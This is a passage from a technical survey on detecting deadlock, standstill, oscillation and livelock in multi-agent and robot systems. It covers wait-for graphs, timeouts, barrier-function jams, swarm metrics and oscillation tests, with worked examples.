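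| 9:00:08 | Ben starts waiting for Ada's trolley | Ben → Ada |

The monitor now has a cycle of two arrows, but in reality the first had disappeared before the second appeared. Ada is riding the lift and will return the trolley after its delivery. This is a phantom deadlock, and aborting Ada's job to break it would destroy useful work.

Knapp describes a deadlock detection method by Obermarck, implemented in the database System R, in which computers sent each other pieces of the wait-for graph. Obermarck had published a proof that the method was correct, but the computers recorded their pieces at different times, so it could report phantoms (deadlocks that did not exist). Knapp notes that several other published algorithms, also "proved" correct, reported phantoms, missed real deadlocks or did both.

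Obermarck suggested validating the cycles that the algorithm found. For this to work, the monitor should finish its first round of readings before starting the second, and each request needs its own number. If every agent in the cycle is still waiting on the same numbered request in the second round, all of those waits were in progress at the same time between the two rounds. Without the numbers, the monitor could miss that Ada got the lift, finished with it and started waiting for it again between readings. The monitor also has to ask the agent at the other end of each arrow whether it has granted the request, because Ada will keep reporting that it is waiting until Ben's message granting the request arrives.

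With a consistent snapshot, described earlier, the monitor doesn't need a second round. The snapshot may also show Ada still waiting for the lift and Ben already waiting for the trolley, but it will then include Ben's release message in transit. The monitor uses that message to delete the arrow from Ada to Ben, which removes the cycle. The probe algorithm also guards against false cycles, because Ben's controller discards a probe from Ada if Ben has already granted the request.

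Some systems are less prone to phantoms by design. Many databases use two-phase locking, which forbids a transaction from acquiring a lock after it has released one. Knapp cites a proof that phantoms can then occur only if a transaction aborts on its own. Ben broke this rule by giving up the lift and then requesting a trolley. A moving robot can hardly follow it, because it keeps claiming floor ahead and releasing floor behind. If agents can give up waiting on their own, no method can rule out phantoms.

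### Timeouts

The detector with the lowest overhead uses a timer instead of a graph. The monitor starts the timer when an agent begins to wait and assumes a deadlock if the wait exceeds a limit T. This takes almost no messages and works even if the holder of the missing resource is unknown.

A timeout can also catch failures that the wait-for graph misses. In an example from Chandy and colleagues, one agent waits for another, which will reply when it finishes running a loop. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop will end, so they assume that it may, and their method reports no deadlock. A timeout eventually raises an alarm, but it also raises one for a loop that would have finished a minute later.

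Suppose a hospital's robots have 10,000 healthy waits a day, which last 10 seconds on average and exceed T seconds with probability e^(−T/10). The robots also deadlock five times a day, with three robots in each deadlock. When a wait exceeds T seconds, the monitor aborts the robot's job, which means repeating two minutes of work. In a deadlock, all three robots stand idle for about T seconds before the monitor acts.

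| Limit T | Healthy jobs aborted per day | Robot-minutes lost to healthy jobs aborted | Robot-minutes lost in deadlock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 498 | 996 | 7.5 | 1,003 |
| 60 s | 25 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| 90 s | 1.2 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 120 s | 0.06 | 0.1 | 30 | 30 |

With n healthy waits of average length μ, a cost c per needless abort, and d deadlocks of m robots each, the daily loss is

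L(T) = n · c · e^(−T/μ) + d · m · T.

It is smallest at T = μ · ln(n · c / (μ · d · m)). Here this is 10 · ln 8,000, or about 90 seconds. (The formula leaves out the repeated work after a real deadlock, which is the same for every T.)

The weakness of this calculation is that μ changes. If a busy day doubles the average healthy wait to 20 seconds, a 90-second limit aborts 111 healthy jobs instead of one or two. The monitor would therefore do the most damage when the hospital most needs its robots. A longer limit gives some protection, but each additional minute adds 15 robot-minutes a day of waiting in real deadlocks.

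Chandy and colleagues make better use of the timer by starting a probe search only after an agent has waited for T. Setting T too short then wastes messages but loses no work. With T at 30 seconds, the monitor would start 498 needless searches a day. If there are 20 robots and each waits for at most two others, those searches would send at most about 20,000 probes, a light load for a modern network. The robots would lose only 7.5 robot-minutes a day waiting in deadlocks. A probe search requires records of which agent holds which resource, and where those are missing, a timeout on its own may be the only option.

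### A factory and two video games

*Runtime Monitoring of Multi-agent Manufacturing Systems for Deadlock Detection Based on Models* (Mani, Garousi and Far, 2009) reduces the number of searches in a different way. It covers factories where agents control the production equipment and a deadlock costs time and money. Before the system runs, the method checks the system's design models for places where a deadlock could occur. At runtime, the monitor starts detection queries only for agents flagged in that check, and the agents pass the queries on through a dedicated protocol. Mani's thesis from the same year, *Testing and monitoring multi-agent systems for deadlock detection based on UML models*, uses diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs, for both testing and monitoring.

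This reduces the number of messages, and the reduction should be largest in a factory where the models can rule out most combinations of agents. If engineers add a machine or change a route without updating the models, a new circular wait may involve only agents that the monitor never queries.

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a wait-for graph with language-model planning. A single model writes a list of steps for each of several game characters, and a conventional program carries out the lists. Some steps are explicit instructions to wait for a teammate to start or finish a particular step, or for something in the game world, such as a pot being ready. An instruction such as "attack after your teammate arrives" becomes a condition that the program can check.

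The program checks for deadlock at every frame of the game. When agent i starts waiting for agent j, the program tests whether a path of arrows already leads from j to i. If one does, an arrow from i to j would complete a cycle, so the model writes a new plan. Otherwise, the program adds the arrow and removes it when the wait ends. The graph therefore never contains a cycle, and if each agent waits for at most one other, a check takes at most about as many steps as there are agents. In one example, the plan sends two cooks through the same floor tile, which can leave each waiting for the other. When the program detects the cycle, the model writes a plan in which one cook waits for the other to pass.

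The detector's design leaves two gaps. First, a wait may contain "or", as in "until Ada or Dan has finished", and a cycle that includes such a wait does not prove a deadlock. Second, waits for things in the game world add no arrows to the graph. If one cook waits for the pot to be full and the other waits for the first cook before filling it, both are stuck but the graph has only one arrow. You and colleagues state that the detector does not classify unmet waits for the game world as deadlocks. They leave those waits to a time limit or to a second component, the staleness detector, which estimates whether changes in the game have made the plan obsolete.

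SyncPlan performed well overall. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, it completed the task in 96.1% of undisturbed runs, compared with 91.3% for the best competing language-model system. The experimenters then disturbed the game by making a cook drop an item, scattering ingredients from the pot or moving a cook elsewhere. The success rates on three kitchen layouts were:

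| Layout | SyncPlan | Best competing language-model system | Best game-specific agent without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 93.0% | 71.5% | 88.7% |
| Ring | 88.3% | 76.0% | 96.2% |
| Symmetric | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

In Honor of Kings, a battle game with two teams of five, SyncPlan eliminated the designated enemy in 86.3% of runs, while the best competitor did so in 68.7% with one language model and 71.4% with another. Most of this lead came from training. With the same two untrained models, SyncPlan reached 72.1% and 74.4%, about three points ahead of the competitor and within the reported variation.

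None of these results isolates the value of deadlock detection. The only component You et al. removed for comparison was the staleness detector. Without it, success fell from 94.1% to 82.3% in the disturbed Coordination kitchen and from 86.3% to 71.4% in Honor of Kings. In undisturbed Overcooked, removing it made no difference, and the cycle check was active in both versions. With only two cooks, the only possible cycle between different agents is the simplest kind, in which each waits for the other.

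Training makes the check's contribution harder to judge. The trial-and-error training penalized deadlock more than any other failure, and the deadlock rate fell as training went on. If a model has learned to write plans without circular waits, the detector has fewer deadlocks to catch. You and colleagues caution that the training curves do not show that any single component caused the final improvement.

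The comparisons do provide indirect evidence about false alarms. When the fully trained system replanned at fixed intervals, whether or not it needed to, its success rate in the disturbed Coordination kitchen was only 23.5%. You et al. attribute this to interrupting partly completed plans. A detector that mistakes an "or" cycle for a deadlock would interrupt plans in the same way, though presumably far less often. Measuring what the cycle check contributes would require running the same planner without it and counting how often the agents stay stuck.

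## Detecting standstill and abnormal motion in robot teams and swarms

A monitor needs records of requests and grants to draw a wait-for graph. Two robots that meet in an open hall may have requested nothing from each other, so the graph has no edge between them. Both can still stop permanently, often because of their collision-avoidance software. A monitor has to recognise this kind of deadlock from the robots' motion, and in a large swarm it has to do so without tracking every pair.

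### How a collision rule brings two robots to a halt

Many mobile robots have two layers of control. One layer steers towards the goal, and the other corrects its commands when they would lead to a collision. A common tool for the second layer is the control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robots are safe, zero at the limit and negative when they are too close. For robots i and j at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, with a minimum distance D, it can be

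h = |pᵢ − pⱼ|² − D².

The arrangements with h ≥ 0 form the safe set, and those with h = 0 are its boundary. The safety layer lets h shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −γ · h,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Of all the commands that satisfy this condition, the robot uses the one closest to what its goal layer asks for.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other and share the duty of braking equally. When they are a distance d apart, the condition limits each robot's speed to

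γ · (d² − D²) / (4d).

If D is 1 metre, γ is 1 per second and both goal layers command 0.5 m/s, the limit has no effect until the robots are 2.4 metres apart. It then falls to 0.38 m/s at 2 metres, 0.05 m/s at 1.1 metres and zero at 1 metre. The robots stand still even though both goal layers still command 0.5 m/s. Neither robot moves sideways, because both goals lie straight ahead and the correction acts only along the line between the robots.

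Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, describe this as a balance of forces. They write the final command uᵢ as

uᵢ = ûᵢ + ½ · Σⱼ μᵢⱼ · (pᵢ − pⱼ),

where ûᵢ is the command from the goal layer and μᵢⱼ is the strength of the push away from robot j, which is zero as long as j does not restrict i. A robot is in deadlock if uᵢ = 0 while ûᵢ ≠ 0, so that the pull towards the goal and the push from the neighbours cancel. Grover and colleagues prove that a deadlocked robot always has at least one neighbour at exactly the minimum distance. Deadlock therefore lies on the boundary of the safe set, where any further step towards the goal would break the safety rule.

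If two robots and their goals lie on one line, and each goal is beyond the other robot, the pair deadlocks for every choice of positive gains, even if the two robots are tuned differently. The robot that drives harder toward its goal only starts braking earlier. Three identical robots also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side. In the laboratory, three Khepera robots stalled in this way until somebody intervened. Real robots are rarely lined up perfectly, and a small nudge can free them on an open floor, but they can then jam again.

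There are too many possible jams for a monitor to check against a list of known ones. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes each jam by which pairs of robots are blocking each other. N robots form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most 2^(N(N−1)/2) such patterns. This upper limit is 8 for three robots and about 35 trillion for ten, although many of the patterns are geometrically impossible.

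### Rules that detect a robot that has stopped

The simplest rule looks for robots that stand still away from their goals. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, study doorways, hallways and corridor intersections. They define a deadlock as a zero command that lasts for a time β, typically a few seconds, while the robot is not yet at its goal. A monitor that measures speed instead of reading commands can test whether

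|vᵢ| < v_min throughout the last β seconds, and |pᵢ − gᵢ| > r,

where vᵢ is the robot's velocity, gᵢ is its goal and r is how close counts as having arrived.

The speed threshold v_min must be above zero. Once both head-on robots are braking, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt), so in theory they keep moving towards each other ever more slowly and never fully stop. In the example above, their speed falls below 1 cm/s about 4.8 seconds after braking begins. With v_min at 1 cm/s and β at 3 seconds, the alarm comes nearly 8 seconds after the robots start to brake.

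This rule also fires when an operator has told a robot to pause. The definition from Grover and colleagues avoids that false alarm because the goal layer of a paused robot commands no movement. To apply this definition, the monitor needs both commands from the robot's software, so a ceiling camera is no longer enough. When the command sets acceleration instead of speed, a coasting robot can also have a zero command, so the definition in the 2019 paper also requires zero velocity.

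Neither version can immediately distinguish a deadlocked robot from one that is letting another through a door, because in both cases the goal layer commands movement and the safety layer blocks it. The monitor can only wait longer, which brings back the timeout's trade-off. Both versions also miss the sidestepping robots in the corridor, which never stand still. Detecting them requires tests for repeated motion.

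### Rules that warn before the robots stop

Chandra and colleagues also propose a liveness function, which a monitor can compute while the robots are still moving. It measures the angle between the direction from robot i to robot j and the velocity of i relative to j. If the angle is zero, the two are on a collision course. In the simpler form that Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, use, it is

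ℓ = arccos( (pⱼ − pᵢ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) / (|pⱼ − pᵢ| · |vᵢ − vⱼ| + ε) ),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Both papers warn of a deadlock when ℓ is at most about 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. (They print the formula with both differences in the same order, which gives π for robots closing head-on. Reversing one of them, as here, gives the zero that their explanations call for.)

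The threshold comes from a doorway. Two robots of length l are both at a distance d from it. The faster one has to travel d + l to clear the doorway before the slower one has travelled d, so it must be at least 1 + l/d times as fast. When the robots are one length away, this ratio is 2. For robots that approach at right angles, the function is 0 at equal speeds and

π/4 − arctan(1/2) ≈ 0.32

when one is twice as fast as the other. The warning therefore covers pairs in which neither robot is fast enough to get through first. Demanding a larger ratio produces more false alarms, as Chandra and colleagues point out, because the robots then react to encounters that would have resolved themselves.

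The formula ignores distance, so ℓ is zero even for two robots on a collision course at opposite ends of a warehouse. It is also zero when a robot is slowly catching up with another in an orderly queue. More seriously, the warning disappears once the deadlock is complete. When both robots have stopped, their relative velocity is zero, so the fraction is zero and ℓ is π/2, far above the threshold. A monitor that uses this formula therefore also needs a rule for detecting standstill.

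Chen and Chandra tested LIVEPOINT on two simulated quadrotors, 50 times at a narrow doorway and 50 times at an intersection. The program computes the liveness function ℓ before every move and changes the robots' speeds if ℓ is too low. There were no collisions or deadlocks. Without the liveness function, the robots collided in all 100 runs. A competing method that plans ahead with a barrier function but has no liveness check collided in all 50 doorway runs and deadlocked in all 50 intersection runs.

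These results provide limited evidence. In each scenario, every method had the same outcome in all 50 runs, which suggests that the runs were nearly identical. The robots also started at equal distances from the bottleneck, the situation the function is designed for. The comparison shows that the warning and the speed change work together in that situation, but Chen and Chandra do not report how often the warning was unnecessary.

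Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, derive a warning from the barrier function itself. Each robot i computes a risk

Rᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) · Σⱼ ( −dhᵢⱼ/dt − α(hᵢⱼ) ) + φ,

where N is the number of robots, −dhᵢⱼ/dt is how fast the safety margin to robot j is shrinking because of i's own motion, α(hᵢⱼ) is the fastest shrinkage that the safety rule allows for the pair, and φ is a constant that keeps the risk positive. A deadlock indicator then turns the risk into a number between 0 and 1:

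ζᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(Rᵢ − c))).

The designer chooses c, the risk at which the indicator reaches one half, and s, which sets how sharply it rises there. The indicator rises before robots stop, as they approach each other. Unlike the liveness function, it can stay high after they stop, because a stationary neighbour at the minimum distance still contributes the highest value the safety rule permits.

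In a simulation, four robots had to swap places across an open area. With an ordinary barrier function, they stalled after about 70 time steps. When the indicator switched on a detour as needed, they all reached their goals, and sooner than with an existing method that always applies deadlock avoidance. Zhang and colleagues also simulated up to 12 robots and ran four real ones around a stationary fifth. They report travel progress but no rates of missed deadlocks or false alarms. Any close approach raises the indicator, even when two robots are passing safely side by side.

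Because the risk is an average over all the other robots, distant robots may also mask a local jam. Suppose α(h) = h and D is 1 metre. If two robots are stuck nose to nose while ten others work about 10 metres away, the blocking robot contributes 0 and each of the others about −99, so the average is about −90. With only the two stuck robots, it would be 0. The tests would not have revealed this, since the robots started symmetrically around the area. Averaging only over nearby robots would probably fix it.

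| Rule | Data needed | When it fires | Healthy behaviour that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed away from the goal | Speed, position, goal | A few seconds after the stop | Pausing on request, waiting at a door |
| Zero final command, non-zero goal command | Both control layers | At the stop, or after a set delay | Waiting at a door |
| Liveness function | Positions and velocities of a pair | Before the stop, but not after it | Catching up in a queue |
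| Deadlock indicator | Positions and velocities of all robots | Before the stop, and possibly after it | Working or driving close together |

### Measuring a swarm as a whole

An operator cannot follow the 499,500 pairs of robots in a swarm of 1,000, and the radio traffic may be too much for a monitor. *Swarm Mentality* (Kempa, Cramer and Frank, 2022), from NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes presenting the swarm to its operator as a single entity, so that supervising it takes hardly any more work as the number of robots grows. This requires measures that describe the whole group.

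One such measure is polarisation, the length of the average heading vector. If eᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction that robot i is facing, then

P = | (1/N) · Σᵢ eᵢ |.

If 100 robots all face east, P is 1. If 80 face east and 20 face west, P is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, and if they split evenly between the two directions, P is 0. When a swarm is supposed to travel together, a fall in P shows that the swarm is breaking up or that two streams of robots are heading towards each other.

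However, polarisation can be 0 in a healthy swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) gives an example in which six agents drive anticlockwise around a circle at equal distances. Their headings cancel, so P is 0. The paper identifies this pattern, called milling, by the agents' average speed and how closely their motion fits a circle. It also measures how tightly the agents cluster and how evenly they are spaced. By these definitions, the six agents are both "milling" and "diffusing", so a monitor must be given the intended pattern before it can report a different one as a fault.

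Polarisation can also be 1 in a swarm that has stopped. A column of robots stuck behind a closed door still faces the same way. To detect this, the monitor can combine density, the number of robots per square metre, with throughput, the number that pass a line each second. In a corridor of width w, with density ρ and average speed v, the throughput is

q = ρ · v · w.

In a corridor 2 metres wide, with half a robot per square metre moving at 1 m/s, one robot passes per second. If density rises to two robots per square metre and speed falls to 0.1 m/s, throughput drops to 0.4 robots per second. Rising density with falling throughput is better evidence of a jam than either sign alone, because low throughput may only mean that there is little work, and high density is normal around a charging station.

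Since these measures are averages, a monitor may not need data from every robot. *Swarm Analytics* (2022) describes two general approaches to recognising swarm behaviour, tracking features of the swarm over time and using models of typical and atypical behaviour. Both need a large enough sample. If the robots face in random directions, the polarisation of a large swarm is close to 0, but a random sample of m robots typically gives about 1/√m. This is 0.45 for five robots, which could look like partial alignment, and 0.1 for a hundred.

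Small samples are much worse at finding individual faults. If a fraction f of a large swarm has failed, a random sample of m robots contains no failed robots with probability (1 − f)^m. When 2% have failed, a sample of 20 misses them all about two times in three. Having the robots check each other makes more sense for finding these faults.

### Finding the robot that moves differently

Most models of collective motion assume that every robot in view is healthy. *Bugs with Features* (2025) lists a robot stopping permanently without its neighbours recognising the fault as one of the most severe failures. The neighbours keep adjusting their own motion to the stopped robot. One remedy is for each robot to predict how its neighbours should move and mark a neighbour as faulty if it is much slower than expected. This method is passive because the faulty robot does not have to send anything. Active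 methods rely on robots to signal their condition or monitor their own processes, which a robot that has lost power may be unable to do.

The monitor also needs to know how large a deviation has to be before it counts as a fault. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a test for robots that can receive data by more than one route. A robot collects data through its usual sources and through backup paths, then calculates for each path

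LLR = log( likelihood of the data if there is a fault / likelihood if there is none ).

It sets the threshold from the median and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of these values. A few extreme readings hardly affect either number, and the threshold adapts when all the data become noisier. The robot counts the backup paths that exceed the threshold to decide whether there is a fault.

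Comparing a robot with its neighbours works when most of them are healthy, but in a jam it can flag the wrong robot. If nine of ten robots at a doorway have stopped, a speed of zero is normal for the group, and the test flags the one still moving. Throughput would reveal the jam but not which robot caused it, so the two measurements complement each other.

A better comparison accounts for the robot's situation. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to predict how likely a robot's motion is, given the swarm's positions as it spreads out over an area. The detector flags robots with unlikely motion as antagonistic, meaning they are working against the deployment. It could presumably find broken robots too, though unlikely motion does not show whether the cause is sabotage, a worn wheel or an unusual obstacle.

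Another approach is to monitor local properties, which are rules that each member can check, and infer from any violations whether an anomaly endangers the whole group. *Reasoning About Emergent Behaviors at Runtime*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, presents DRIVE, a framework that does this for collective systems such as a platoon of closely spaced trucks. In a truck platooning case study, DRIVE detected every violation of the safety properties. It answered most queries in under 1 millisecond and the slowest in 11 milliseconds, which is fast enough for vehicles on a road.

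DRIVE's results concern safety, so they do not show that it would notice a platoon that has stopped for no reason. Stationary trucks still keep their distance from each other, so detecting the stop would require a local rule with a deadline, such as "each truck advances at least 10 metres every two minutes unless the road ahead is blocked". As in DecAMon's meeting example, there may also be failures in which every member obeys its own rules but their combined behaviour is wrong.

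### When a normal manoeuvre looks like a fault

A monitor confuses a manoeuvre with a fault when both produce the same readings for longer than its alarm delay. Suppose the robots in a swarm of 100 reverse direction one after another, each turning quickly on the spot. Polarisation starts at 1, falls to about 0 when half of them have turned, and returns to 1. At the halfway point, polarisation alone cannot distinguish the reversal from two groups about to collide. If a reversal normally takes 10 seconds, the monitor should raise an alarm only when polarisation stays low for clearly longer than that, or when average speed also drops.

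Detours cause a similar problem for monitors that measure progress by straight-line distance to the goal, because a robot driving around a shelf may first move further away. The robots of Zhang and colleagues make detours to avoid deadlock, and such a monitor could mistake these detours for failures. Measuring the remaining length of the planned path is better, as long as the monitor allows for a sudden increase when the robot changes its plan.

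Crowding makes individual robots even harder to judge. *Disentangling intrinsic motion from neighbourhood effects in heterogeneous collective motion* (2021) studies groups in which a minority wants to go in a different direction from the rest. A simple observer averages each agent's velocity over a period and classifies the agent by its net direction. This observer underestimates the size of the minority unless the agents can move very freely, and it may miss the minority entirely when mobility is low. Neighbours affect how each agent moves, so an agent's path is a poor guide to what it is trying to do. For the same reason, a monitor can mistake a healthy robot trapped behind a broken one for another broken robot.

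If the monitor has access to a robot's goal command, it can tell that a trapped robot is trying to move. Robots can also announce manoeuvres such as docking or giving way, so that the monitor suspends the relevant rule. Each suspension needs a time limit, because otherwise the rule would stay suspended indefinitely if a robot broke down while docking.

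## Detecting oscillation and livelock

A standstill rule misses both the sidestepping robots and a group of cooling units that keep overshooting their target. To detect such failures, a monitor must find repetition in the system's behaviour and determine whether it is harmful. For measured quantities such as temperature or price, tested methods are available from engineering work on process plants and power grids. For discrete behaviour such as moves, edits and messages, the monitor can look for joint states that recur while the task makes no progress.

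### Why agents that settle alone can swing together

The cooling units described earlier acted on current readings. Real readings are usually a little old, because sensors, networks and the agents themselves take time. Suppose each agent acts on a reading that is one step old. If x(t) is the shared error at step t and k is the sum of the agents' gains, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−1).

Trying a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, and therefore

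z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2.

For positive k up to 1/4, both values of z are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the error dies away without oscillating. Above 1/4, the number under the root is negative, z is complex, and the error swings:

x(t) = A · (√k)ᵗ · cos(θt + φ), with cos θ = 1/(2√k).

The starting conditions determine A and φ. The factor (√k)ᵗ makes the swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1. If k is exactly 1, the swings stay the same size and repeat every six steps.

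Now take agents with a gain of 0.15 each. One agent alone has k = 0.15, and ten together have k = 1.5. If an error of 10 appears and the first corrections take effect at step 2, the error develops as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Ten agents | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 | 10 | −44.4 |

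By step 2 the ten agents have overshot, but they are still responding to the error of 10 they read at step 1, so they push the error down by another 15. The swings roughly triple in size with each cycle. If their readings were current, the same ten agents would multiply the error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 each step and soon settle.

Six of these agents still settle, because k is 0.9, but adding a seventh, identical agent raises k to 1.05 and the swings start to grow. This is a simple case of what Hammond and colleagues call a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour after a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents. They also point out that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, reliably finds the best strategy for a single agent under modest conditions but can cycle forever when several agents use it.

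In a real system, the swings cannot grow without limit. A cooling unit already running at full power cannot respond any harder, so the swings usually level off at some large size. A steady oscillation therefore doesn't prove that the underlying system is stable.

### Many AI agents reacting to one price

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a similar danger in markets in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report written for the Australian government and published in August 2026. Under the heading of destabilising dynamics, they share Hammond and colleagues' worry about agents that all respond alike to a common signal.

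In their example, agents shop for insurance or energy on behalf of many consumers, and a few sellers offer similar services. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it. The seller then raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents move to the next cheapest seller, which raises its price too. In the model, the gain depends on how many customers switch for a given price difference, and the delay is the time the sellers take to react. An agent that compares prices every hour raises the total gain far more than a person who does so once a year, even if both want the same thing.

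The example is hypothetical. The real case Reid and colleagues cite is the 2010 flash crash, in which the trading algorithms were not language models. In their view, the new element is that feedback loops of this speed and scale could spread beyond high-frequency trading.

No single participant observes the whole pattern, so they propose monitoring across marketplaces, including measures of how closely the agents' actions correlate. One possible measure is

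V = Var(Σᵢ aᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the action of agent i at each step and Var is the variance over time. V is about 1 if the agents act independently, and N if N equally active agents act exactly in step. A high V is not proof of a fault, because a cold snap also makes everybody buy more energy at once. The monitor should check whether the price is swinging as well.

Reid and colleagues also propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to slow and damp the loop. In the model, such a delay can make the loop less stable. If the agents still act at every step but on readings that are two steps old, the limit on k falls from 1 to about 0.62, and the maximum number of stable agents with a gain of 0.15 falls from six to four. A delay helps if each agent must wait for the effect of its last action before acting again. The agents then act on current readings,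 which raises the limit to 2 and the maximum to thirteen agents, although each step takes longer. The delay may also give people time to step in.

### Zero crossings and autocorrelation

A large process plant can have thousands of signals, too many for operators to inspect by eye. Oscillations are common and expensive. Typical causes are sticking valves, badly tuned controllers, and controllers that interfere with each other.

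One widely used test measures how regularly a signal crosses its average. In pure noise, the intervals between crossings vary about as much as their average length, but in a regular swing they vary much less. Tikkala, Zakharov and Jämsä-Jounela (2014), in *A method for detecting non-stationary oscillations in process plants*, give the standard form of the test as

r = m / (3s),

where m is the mean interval between crossings and s is the standard deviation of the intervals. The test reports an oscillation if r is greater than 1.

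Suppose a monitor reads a hall's temperature once a minute, fast enough for the swings it is looking for. Over 24 minutes it records these deviations from the average, in tenths of a degree:

2, 3, 1, −2, −3, −1, 1, 3, 2, −1, −3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −1, −3, −2, 1, 3, 2, 1, −2, −4

1. The sign changes after readings 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 22.
2. The intervals between these crossings are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 minutes.
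3. Their mean is 3.17 and their standard deviation is 0.41.
4. So r = 3.17 / (3 · 0.41) ≈ 2.6, and the test reports an oscillation.
5. A full swing contains two crossings, so the period is about 2 · 3.17 = 6.3 minutes.

For a signal with intervals of 1, 4, 1, 2, 6 and 1 minutes, r would be only 0.4.

Six intervals are fewer than the recommended minimum of ten that Guo, Xie and colleagues cite in *Real-time Detector for Time-variant Oscillation with Modified Intrinsic Time-scale Decomposition*. They also warn that fewer than four give unreliable results. Ten intervals cover five full swings, so a monitor needs about five hours of data to confirm a swing that repeats every hour. Guo and colleagues shorten the wait by separating the signal's fast components from its slow ones, so the monitor can report a fast swing without waiting for enough data on a slow one.

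Autocorrelation is less sensitive to noise. It compares the signal with a copy of itself shifted by L steps:

ρ(L) = Σ x(t) · x(t+L) / Σ x(t)².

In the hall, ρ is −0.77 at a shift of 3 minutes, because peaks then line up with troughs. It is 0.16 at 5 minutes, 0.64 at 6 and 0.49 at 7, and the peak at 6 indicates a period of about 6 minutes. Even a perfectly regular oscillation would not reach 1 at this shift, because only 18 of the 24 readings have another reading 6 minutes later to compare with. Seborg and Miao patented a way to judge how strongly a signal oscillates (*Automatic detection of excessively oscillatory feedback control loops*, 1998). Their method uses the depth of the first trough in the autocorrelation and the height of the first peak after it.

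Thornhill, Huang and Zhang, in *Detection of multiple oscillations in control loops*, combine the two ideas by testing the zero crossings of the autocovariance, which is essentially the autocorrelation before scaling. They filter the data to examine one frequency range at a time, so they can find two or more oscillations in the same signal.

Tikkala and colleagues took a different route, testing the signal itself after removing slow trends. They also replaced the mean interval with the median, which a few stray crossings hardly affect. They then compared their method with three older ones on 35 industrial signals:

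| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikkala and colleagues' zero-crossing test | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Autocorrelation test | 68.6% | 11.4% | 20.0% |
| Error-area test, modified version | 51.4% | 2.9% | 45.7% |
| Error-area test, original version | 37.1% | 0% | 62.9% |

The error-area tests look for regular, large deviations by measuring the area between the signal and its target from one crossing to the next.

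The false-alarm figures look better than they are because Tikkala and colleagues left out most pure-noise signals, and only eight of the 35 signals had no oscillation. The autocorrelation test raised a false alarm on at least four of these eight. Their own test raised none, but zero out of eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. They also excluded signals with sudden steps, which would be common in a system where agents start and stop jobs.

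Which test works better depends on the signal. On a signal with a rising trend, the autocorrelation test missed a clear oscillation that the new method found. On a noisy signal, the autocorrelation test found an oscillation that the new method missed, because noise near the centre line produced false crossings. The autocorrelation test also reported an oscillation in a noise signal that happened to have one dominant frequency. For a multi-agent system, it would make sense to run both tests and keep watching when they disagree.

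### The spectrum and the damping ratio

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. The monitor computes it by fitting sine waves of different frequencies to the data. In the hall, a wave with a period of 6 minutes accounts for 86% of the variation, so the spectrum has a tall peak at that frequency. A spectrum can separate several oscillations that overlap in time, and it depends less on where a noisy signal crosses its average.

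Electricity grids always have some spectral peaks, because distant groups of generators exchange energy in slow swings that random changes in demand keep setting off. NERC's *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, explains that each large grid has roughly half a dozen patterns worth tracking. One in the eastern grid, for example, swings 0.16 to 0.22 times a second. Since such peaks are normal, their presence is a poor reason for an alarm, and operators need to know how quickly the swing would die out.

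The damping ratio measures this. If A₁ and A₂ are the heights of two peaks one full period apart, then

δ = ln(A₁/A₂), and ζ = δ / √(4π² + δ²).

A positive damping ratio ζ means the swing decays, zero means it persists, and a negative ζ means it grows. *Power System Oscillatory Behaviors* (Follum, Tuffner et al., 2017) uses 7% and −7% as examples of a stable and an unstable system. At 7%, each peak is 64% as high as the last, and at −7% it is 155% as high. In the model with delayed readings, the damping ratio is 5% with six agents, −2% with seven and −17% with ten.

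After a large disturbance, such as a generator tripping, engineers estimate the damping ratio by fitting decaying waves to the swings that follow. In normal operation, they estimate it from the grid's response to small random changes in demand. If they have a good model of the grid, they can also compute it directly. Operators of AI agents rarely have such a model, but most systems have plenty of small random disturbances.

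A damping ratio near zero can also result from a forced oscillation. For example, a faulty steam valve that keeps opening and closing will make the grid swing for as long as the fault lasts, even if the grid itself is well damped. Follum and colleagues show that a forced oscillation can look just like a natural one that persists. An agent that runs a large job every hour could have the same effect on a computer network. Lowering every agent's gain would then do little, because that agent's schedule causes the swing.

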